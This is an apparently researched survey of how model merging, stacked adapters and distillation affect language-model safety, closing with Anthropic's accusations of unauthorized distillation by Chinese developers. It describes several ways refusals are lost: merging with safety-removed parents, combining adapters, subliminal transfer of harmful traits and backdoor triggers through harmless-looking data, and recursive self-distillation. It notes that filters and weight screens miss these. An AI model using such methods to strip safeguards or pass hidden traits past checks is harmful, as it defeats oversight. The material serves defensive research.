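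Mismatches like this are easy to find. Aharon and colleagues took 80 adapters from search results for two popular models and checked whether each one named the right parent and made a measurable change. Only six passed. Many of the other 74 were made for an earlier version of the same model and may work well with that version.

### Averaging two models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of two models and λ is a number between 0 and 1, then

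θ_merged = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, multiplies them to get a refusal score, and refuses if the score is above zero. One parent has the parameters 3 and 1, and the other has −1 and −3. Both score 3, so both refuse. Averaging the parents gives the parameters (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The merged model scores −1, so it answers.

Real merges rarely go this badly wrong. Their parents usually descend from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for an equal-weight merge:

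loss(merged) − average loss of the parents ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

Loss measures a model's errors, L measures how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the parents. The closer the parents are, the less merging can increase the loss. But the bound only limits average error on the data the loss covers. Dangerous requests are a tiny part of most data, so a merge could satisfy the bound and still answer them.

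### A safety floor under merged models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruction-tuned models with their base models, which have only been pretrained, to correct the overconfidence that post-training causes. To check the effect on safety, they measured how well Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B avoided toxic text and how much hazardous knowledge they had. A higher score is safer on the toxicity test, while a lower score is safer on the knowledge test.

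| Weight of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma: toxicity safety | Gemma: hazardous knowledge | Qwen: toxicity safety | Qwen: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

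Most of the damage to safeguards comes from the first 10% of weight given to the base model. That closes about two thirds of the gap between Gemma's two versions and all of the gap between Qwen's. Hazardous knowledge hardly changes, which fits the evidence that models learn most of what they know in pretraining.

A well-meaning developer could easily end up with one of these merges. The equal-weight Gemma merge answered 44.1% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model and 42.4% for the base model. The merge's toxicity score was no better than the base model's.

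Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public. They call the base a "Safety Floor" and claim that any merge is at least as safe as the base alone. Their results don't quite support that last claim, since all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points worse than the base on toxicity, though differences that small may be noise.

A bigger problem is that the base model is a poor assistant. The base version of Gemma followed 19% of the instructions in a standard test. The merge with 90% instruction-tuned weight followed 76%, almost as many as the instruction-tuned model, but lost most of that model's advantage on toxicity. Neither parent offers that combination, so the merge could still add risk even though both parents are public.

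The sweep also didn't include a parent model whose safeguards had been removed. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged three instruction-tuned models with public versions whose refusals someone had removed. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges both rated it so.

| Weight of the safety-removed parent | Qwen2.5-7B compliance | Llama-3.1-8B compliance | Mistral-7B compliance |
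|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 50.7% |
| 40% | 32.5% | 24.7% | 57.8% |
| 60% | 46.0% | 30.7% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 60.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% |

Three other merging methods gave nearly the same results. No merge did worse than its safety-removed parent, but those parents did much worse than the original model. The safety-removed parents are also public, but that rules out new risk only for people who would have looked for them anyway. Someone who downloads a merge because it is good at mathematics may not know that such a parent exists.

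The early steps would also be hard to notice. At 20% weight, the Llama merge answered about five more of the 400 requests than the original, a difference that a short safety test would probably miss. A keyword search could also miss the merge if its page doesn't list the safety-removed parent.

### Predicting harm from an adapter's parameters

Running every uploaded adapter through a safety test would be slow, so several researchers have tried to judge adapters from their parameters alone. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, did this with 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were ordinary adapters. Paul trained eight to make the model less harmless and six, with the same method, to make it less helpful. Another ten were calculated directly, without training, and four were left over from a pilot.

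For each layer, Paul multiplied B and A and broke the product down into its main directions of change. The measurements included how strong each direction was and how closely it matched the same direction in an average ordinary adapter. A simple classifier trained on these measurements to separate ordinary adapters from altered ones correctly classified all 11 adapters not used in its training. It could also distinguish the less harmless adapters from the less helpful ones, but that test included only five adapters.

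Paul then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. Compliance averaged 11.2% with the ordinary adapters, 26.6% with the less harmless ones and 15.3% with the less helpful ones. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This correlation makes the method seem better at grading harm than it is. Ordinary adapters scored close to 0 and both altered groups close to 1, so adapters that barely increased compliance scored about as high as those that increased it much more.

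The method failed completely on the adapters that Paul had calculated without training. The classifier rated every one of them as healthier than any altered adapter of the kind it had learned from. However, these adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so the failure may partly reflect a broken way of making adapters. An automated safety judge flagged nearly all of this text as unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 samples. Paul concludes that a screen needs separate calibration for each training method, which is a serious limitation on a public hub, where uploaders don't have to disclose their method.

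Ma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with full models. They measured how much of a model's change from its parent lay in the same directions as the change made by one known method of removing refusals. For ordinary training in mathematics, coding, medicine, finance or law, the share was about 0.1%. They also checked six public versions of Qwen whose makers said they had removed its refusals. Five complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests. Among these five, the share was 99% for one, about 30% for two, and similar to that of ordinary training for the other two.

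Narrower screens may still be worthwhile. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to flag image-model adapters trained on child sexual abuse material without generating any images, so moderators don't have to produce the material they are looking for. It presents the method as one moderation check among others. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes a similar first check for hidden triggers, because a hub may need to screen many adapters before running any.

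### Merging that preserves refusals

Merging can also restore safeguards. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, and its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. To repair it, they first subtracted the base model's parameters from the instruction-tuned model's, layer by layer, to estimate the directions in which post-training had moved the model. They then calculated

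ρ = cos(ΔW, C·ΔW)

for each layer, where ΔW is the change from fine-tuning and C projects it onto those directions. A low ρ means that the layer moved away from them. Only layers below a set threshold were averaged with the same layers of a second adapter, trained on examples of safe answers. The harmful rate fell to 8.8%, lower than before the fine-tuning, and mathematics accuracy stayed at about 78%.

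Ma and colleagues merged a different mathematics adapter into the same Llama model, and its compliance fell from 17% to about 7%. They attribute most of that drop to how their judges scored copyright requests. Adapters on the same topic can therefore have quite different safety results, so a label such as "math" is not enough to judge whether an adapter is safe.

They also tested a repair for merges with a safety-removed parent. It deletes the part of the change that matches the known removal directions. With one such parent at 60% weight, the repair reduced Qwen's compliance from 46% to 18%, about the same as the unmodified model's. With another parent, compliance fell only from 47% to 45%, because that parent's refusals had been weakened in some other way. Both repairs also depend on the developer wanting to keep the refusals, since someone who wants an unsafe merge can skip them.

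### Why separate checks can't certify a combination

People often load several adapters at once, which adds their changes together:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Two adapters can each pass a safety test alone but fail it when combined, because their effects on refusal can add up. For example, a model might refuse any request with a refusal score above zero and give a dangerous request a score of 3. If two adapters each lower that score by 2, the model still refuses with either one alone, because the score is 1, but it answers with both, because the score is −1.

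Combining adapters can also reduce a model's abilities. Aharon and colleagues combined four adapters that had passed both of their checks, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. The coding adapter alone had lowered it only to 59.8%. Halving the weight of every adapter returned the mathematics score to normal but raised the programming score only to 56.1%. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports an average loss of about 20 points from merging standard adapters, and about 5 points from merging adapters designed to interfere less with one another.

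In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical prompts were and another to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. The first graded 77% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88% of the disguised requests. When the two were merged in four different ways, the merged models still refused 81% to 85%, but none graded more than 12.9% correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four grades. The refusal training had changed the parameters four to five times as much as the grading training had, so it dominated the average. An app that relied on a merged model to sort mild risks from severe ones would have lost that ability, even though the model still refused well.

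This experiment used one pair of one-billion-parameter models, and its programming results are not direct evidence about refusals. They show that two adapters passing tests separately doesn't guarantee that the combined model will pass, but not how often two safe adapters make an unsafe model. Ma and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers exploit this gap.

Checking every combination in advance isn't practical. A hub with 1,000 adapters for one model would have 499,500 possible pairs, before anyone varied the weights or added a third adapter. Checks on individual parts can still catch a wrong parent or a known harmful adapter. To catch other problems, whoever assembles the final model has to test it as a whole, which takes one test regardless of the number of parts. That test needs to include active attempts to get around refusals, because Ma and colleagues found that models with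 similar compliance rates on plain requests differed widely under such attempts.

If the finished model fails, it may be hard to tell which part caused the failure. When someone adds several adapters together and saves only the sum, many different sets of adapters could have produced it, and recovering the models that went into a merge is itself a research problem. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to combine many adapters into one, acknowledges that this makes it harder to trace behavior back to the people who supplied them. Each of those people could truthfully say that their own adapter had passed its test.

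## Distillation experiments: what a student model inherits from its teacher

A distilled student may inherit from its teacher only through training on the teacher's outputs, whereas a merged model is computed directly from its parents' parameters. Developers like distillation because it cheaply gives a small model some of a large model's ability, and because they can check the outputs for harmful material before training on them. Experiments since 2025 show that this check can miss a lot. Students have picked up preferences, a tendency to give harmful advice and a weaker tendency to refuse from data that looked harmless. Some have also lost safeguards while learning from a fairly safe teacher.

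### Preferences in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe closely followed the original design with two open-weight models. They made a teacher by instructing a copy of a model to love an animal, such as the owl. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and threw away any reply that wasn't a plain list of whole numbers below 1,000. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 30,000 of the remaining replies and asked it about its favorite animals.

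Students of these teachers named the teacher's animal far more often than the original model did. With Llama 3.1 8B, they named it almost every time. As a control, such experiments also train a student on numbers that the original model writes without any instruction about animals, which shows how much number lists alone change a student's answers.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the data by asking other AI models to judge the numbers and by showing the numbers to a model as examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the animal. Shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal depended on their order and not just on a few telltale numbers.

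Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental features of the shared parameters play a large part in linking the animal to the numbers, though they don't claim these features are the only cause. Another possible explanation is that the numbers carry meaning too faint for people to notice. For example, a model that favors cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the parameters of the teacher and the student. Noise should blur meaningful associations and weaken the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

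Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team trained students on number lists, code or written reasoning from a teacher that behaved harmfully, and the students became harmful too.

### Why matching outputs moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small step on some task, which changes its parameters by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs, whether or not they relate to that task. If squared error measures the mismatch, the student's change is approximately

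Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where J records how strongly each parameter affects each output and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. It follows that

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step reduced its error on the task, so the student's error on that task also falls or stays the same, even though the student never trained on it.

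For example, a teacher and student might each have two parameters that start at 0. Training raises the teacher's first parameter by 1 and its second by 2. The student is then trained to match a single output, the sum of the parameters, which is 3 for the teacher and 0 for the student. This training raises both of the student's parameters, moving each toward the teacher's value. If the output were instead twice the first parameter minus the second, it would be 0 for both models and the student would learn nothing. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) states the general condition that a student can follow the teacher's change only if the outputs reveal it.

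The theorem assumes identical starting parameters, very small steps and a student that tries to match the teacher's outputs. It gives the direction of the student's first step but not how much of the trait the student acquires. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the one-step result in a similar way, then extends the analysis to many steps. Real training takes thousands of steps, and a teacher whose parameters have moved far from the starting point may be harder for the student to imitate.

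Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, while a student with the same starting parameters learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students recognized an average of 55% of real digits, when guessing would give 10%.

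About 78% of the student's updates helped with digits, though each helped only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Small, consistent improvements were enough to teach the digits. But removing them required labeled digits, so a developer would have to know which trait to block. A milder defense, which kept the student close to its original behavior early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49%.

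### Teachers from a different family

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found that picking a teacher from another model family does not fully prevent transfer to the student. Cloud's original experiments had suggested that this simple protection would work, because they found no transfer between models with different starting parameters.

Researchers trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median rise in probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed and the median rise was 0.8 points, though the probability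 rose by 61 points in one of these students. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to use language, so a developer might have discarded those students.

Starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but its generated text shows only the token it picked. Among students trained on all the probabilities, those that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage over the others. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

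Some of that transfer is unsurprising, because the probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when the teacher and student shared a model.

### Weakened refusals in student models

A model's preference for an animal is easy to measure but harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal passes to its students. The researchers weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to five degrees. Each weakened teacher answered harmless questions, and the researchers trained a copy of the original model on the answers. They trained a control student on the original model's answers to the same questions. They then gave every model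 100 unsafe requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

They define the transfer ratio as

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is a compliance rate. A ratio of 0 means that none of the weakening reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the student complied with 60% of requests and the control student with 6%. The teacher complied with 92%, up from 4% before the weakening. The ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54 / 88 ≈ 0.61.

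| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Second degree | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Third degree | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fourth degree | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Fifth degree | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

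The table leaves out the first degree because the teachers had barely changed. Qwen's ratio at that degree is 1.00, but it comes from a difference of one answer in the teacher and one in the student.

Llama's students stayed about as safe as the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen's students got worse as soon as the teacher's compliance rose noticeably. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is more robust, but they didn't test this. The ratios are imprecise because they are based on only 100 requests. The uncertainty in the Qwen student's 60% alone would allow a ratio from about 0.50 to 0.72.

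It is also unclear whether all of this transfer was subliminal. The questions were harmless, but the researchers removed only repetitive or failed answers. A teacher with weakened refusals may also write fewer warnings, and a student could learn from that visible difference. The small dataset also suggests that some of the transfer was not subliminal. König and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples, whereas *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) observes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands. A developer who checks only that the questions and answers are harmless would miss the transfer in either case.

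König and colleagues did not distill a second student from the first, so they leave open whether the weakening would build up or fade along a chain of distillations. Their figures allow a guess, since a Qwen teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%. If the student at 60% behaved like that teacher, its own student would also end up near 25%, and the weakening would fade.

### Broad knowledge and hidden rules

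Not every trait passes equally well from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared two traits. Two of the researchers had worked on *Data Laundering*, the earlier study in which a student scored well on a test that only its teacher had seen. In the new study, some teachers had trained on GPQA, the science test used in the earlier one. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests whenever a secret trigger appeared.

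Students trained on either number lists or answers to everyday instructions. For each kind of data, some trained only on the generated text and others also trained on the teacher's probabilities. The table gives averages for four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. Its backdoor results are for the trigger that transferred best.

| What the student learned from | Score on GPQA | Refusals when the trigger appeared |
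|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Number lists, text only | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Number lists, with probabilities | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Everyday answers, text only | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Everyday answers, with probabilities | 31.1% | 57.5% |

Backdoored teachers refused at least 99% of the time when the trigger appeared, but students trained only on their text hardly ever did. One Gemma student trained with the teacher's probabilities for everyday answers refused 85.5% of the time. A backdoored teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so a student can learn almost nothing about the backdoor from its text, but the teacher's probabilities can still shift slightly at many points in that text.

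The GPQA result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a 198-question version of the test, so the average gain from number lists is about six questions. For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, they also tried number lists from a control teacher that had never trained on the test. Those lists raised the student's score too, and it got only three more questions right with lists from the test-trained teacher than with lists from the control.

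ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, provides better evidence. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on number lists from a teacher trained on similar questions, and 47.4% after training on lists from the control teacher. But the Gemma students' scores barely changed, perhaps because they were already high. The researchers ran most combinations only once. Broad knowledge can apparently pass through number lists, but the gains are small and uneven.

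These results suggest that distillation through text alone may filter out a hidden rule that never appears in the text. Mansurov and colleagues warn against relying on this. The rule they tested adds refusals, and a rule that switches refusals off might behave differently.

### Separating the teacher from the data

When a teacher model writes a student's training data, it is hard to tell whether the student got a trait from the teacher or from the subject of the data. Askin and colleagues separated the two in May 2026. They trained teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical tutoring or summaries about sports, and used copies of the original safe model as students. They counted how often each student gave a coherent answer that was harmful, false or unhelpful. This measure is broader than a compliance rate because it includes bad answers to innocent questions.

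For Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The students' rates depended heavily on the data.

| How the student learned | Varied requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| From text that the teacher wrote | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| From its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| From the teacher's text and probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

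Students picked up far less of the teachers' harmful behavior when they learned from mathematics, even though the mathematics set had about six times as many examples. In the middle row, the student trained on no text written by the teacher, which supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student generated.

Askin and colleagues then had one teacher supply the probabilities while a different model wrote the text. With a teacher trained on harmful medical tutoring, a Qwen student gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time on average when that teacher also wrote the text, and 51.7% when a model trained on harmful sports summaries wrote it. When the sports model supplied the probabilities, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%. The student's pattern of failures also followed the teacher's. A student of the medical tutoring teacher did worst on medical advice, whichever model had written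 the text.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determines its size. The swap supports the claim about direction only for students that learn from the teacher's probabilities. When a student learns from text alone, the model that wrote the text is the teacher, so a swap can't separate their effects.

Safe behavior can pass to a student too. The researchers used a safe teacher to train students they had made harmful, using varied requests. All three ways of learning brought the students close to the original model's level of safety. Safe teachers were more effective than harmful ones, which never passed on all of their behavior. The researchers suggest that the original models' extensive safety training made them easier to restore. However, they had damaged these students through narrow fine-tuning, so the result may not hold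 for the safety-removed models that people share online. Restoring a model this way also requires a developer who knows that something is wrong and has a safe teacher.

### Losing safeguards with a safe teacher

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a fairly safe teacher made its students less safe. They wanted to improve refusals in languages other than English, so they collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe requests in ten languages and trained three open-weight models on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other unsafe requests, some in languages that weren't in the training data. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test requests.

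| Student | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Over repeated runs, the increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. The students can't simply have copied o1-mini's mistakes, because Gemma ended up giving seven times as many unsafe answers as o1-mini.

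Zhang and colleagues blame part of the loss on borderline responses, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright. An AI grader classified about a third of the responses as borderline. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, two of the three students became safer than they were before distillation, and the third, Gemma, lost less safety than it had in the original experiment. Training only on refusals also made the training set much smaller, so some of the improvement may come from less training.

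The researchers also suspect that the students forgot some of their earlier training. All three got worse at school mathematics, by about 5 to 8 percentage points. After training on simple refusals, all three were still worse at mathematics, but two became safer. Forgetting alone therefore doesn't explain the safety results. The behavior demonstrated in the responses also seems to have mattered.

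### Repeated self-distillation

A model can also serve as its own teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the model with extra information, such as feedback from a user. The student is the same model without that information, and it learns to give the answers the teacher would give. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. Developers are interested in this because a model can improve without people writing new examples.

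Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that this loop can weaken a model's refusals. Their main experiments used harmful requests that the model answered safely at first, with a harmless remark as the extra information. The remark did not make the original model more compliant. After repeated rounds, compliance on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B.

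Three controls didn't increase compliance: ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's safe answers, self-distillation from a teacher that stayed the same in every round, and a remark that told the model not to help. The harm therefore seems to depend on combining the original remark with a teacher that keeps changing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. They found that the updated model differed most from the original in those first words, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

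The researchers report results for the model with the highest harm scores on a set of validation questions, after excluding models that often wrote nonsense. The figures therefore show how bad the loss can get but not the average loss per round. A round is also a small update inside one developer's training run, so it isn't comparable to a new model that someone publishes and someone else distills.

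Milder conditions had smaller effects. When the extra information came from simulated users who accepted refusals, Qwen's compliance was as high as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the problem by themselves, but harmless requests the researchers had specially selected did. In the main experiments, scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, so a developer who tracks only those scores would see no sign of the loss.

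### What screening the training data can establish

Screening can show that a dataset contains no openly harmful answers, known trigger phrases or mentions of a particular trait, but it can't show that a student trained on that dataset will be safe. It can also improve results when the problem is visible, as with the borderline responses in Zhang's study.

Askin and colleagues used an AI model to remove harmful responses from the teachers' text, but the students still became harmful. They also screened the text that students wrote for themselves. The filter removed 15% to 20% of it, but the students ended up about as harmful as without the filter.

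Rewriting the data doesn't necessarily prevent a student from inheriting its teacher's preferences either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers with a favorite animal paraphrase existing text and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

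Statistical tests might catch some signals that readers miss. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. For Pythia models, then, comparing number frequencies with those of the original model could reveal a change. Hadley and Gultepe found another possible signal. The change that the data would make to the original model's parameters matched the teacher's bias when they had created that bias by altering the model's internal activity. An auditor would still need the original model and some idea of which trait to look for.

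Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher directly and recording which model produced the data. This is more practical than searching the data for every possible trait, but difficult on a public hub. Hugging Face has no field for a distilled model's teacher, so a later user may not know which model to test. A company that distills a rival's model also has a reason not to name it. Tests that infer ancestry from a student's behavior might narrow the possibilities. Testing the teacher isn't enough, though, since o1-mini would have passed a reasonable safety test. The student also needs its own test after training, covering the languages and kinds of requests it will face.

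### How far small experiments carry over

Most of these experiments used models with between 160 million and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues also observed subliminal learning in GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial OpenAI model, so it isn't limited to small open-weight models. But the size of the effect in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another.

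Results on the effect of model size are mixed. In the self-distillation study, the loss of refusals grew steadily with model size, and Qwen3 32B's compliance rose by 64 points. In Zhang's study, the model family seemed to matter more. Gemma-3-12B's unsafe answers rose by 6.8 points, while those of the slightly larger Qwen3-14B rose by only 0.9. Tang and colleagues found that their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but picked up little from them.

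The experiments also make transfer easier than it might be in practice. Most students learned from a single teacher and a narrow set of data, and the researchers tested them right after training. A commercial developer may mix data from many sources and then add its own safety post-training. These studies don't measure how much of a trait would survive the mixing and the added training.

There is little evidence from released models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found similar refusal patterns in two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, possibly because both inherited them from R1. The unmodified DeepSeek student in Sokhansanj's study complied with 39% of unsafe requests. Without the same test on R1 and the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from, that figure can't show whether the student inherited weak refusals from R1, lost strong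 ones during distillation or never had strong ones.

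## Anthropic's accusations of unauthorized distillation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms require customers to get permission before training competing systems on Claude's output.

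Anthropic doesn't object to distillation itself, and notes that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. All three accused companies publish open-weight models, so anything a model learned from Claude could pass to its derivatives without Claude appearing in their declared lineage.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were for | Evidence specific to the company |
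|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

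MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%.

Anthropic claims that the companies collected Claude's outputs, that the outputs improved the companies' models, and that the resulting models lack safeguards. Each claim needs separate evidence, which is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

### Did the companies collect Claude's answers?

Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, metadata attached to the requests and details of the computing infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other unnamed companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. Network addresses alone would be weak evidence, since unrelated users can share one, but metadata that leads to a particular researcher is stronger.

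The MiniMax case is the most detailed because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not its logs. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the post to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported. But a company is well placed to know who uses its servers, and the account is specific enough that the accused companies could contest the details.

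OpenAI and Google have since also accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). These statements may not be fully independent of Anthropic's, since the company said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

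Reuters found other evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that researchers often described the practice openly. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The documents show that the practice is common in China, but they don't identify who was behind the 24,000 accounts.

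### Did the answers improve the companies' models?

Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. Testing this directly would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models and data.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but Zhang and colleagues used only about 28,000 responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to change how often small models refused unsafe requests. The effect on a much larger model might be smaller and would also depend on how the developer used the exchanges.

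Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then learns from Claude's judgment without copying Claude's text.

The Reuters review describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams short of computing power because one expensive query can be useful many times.

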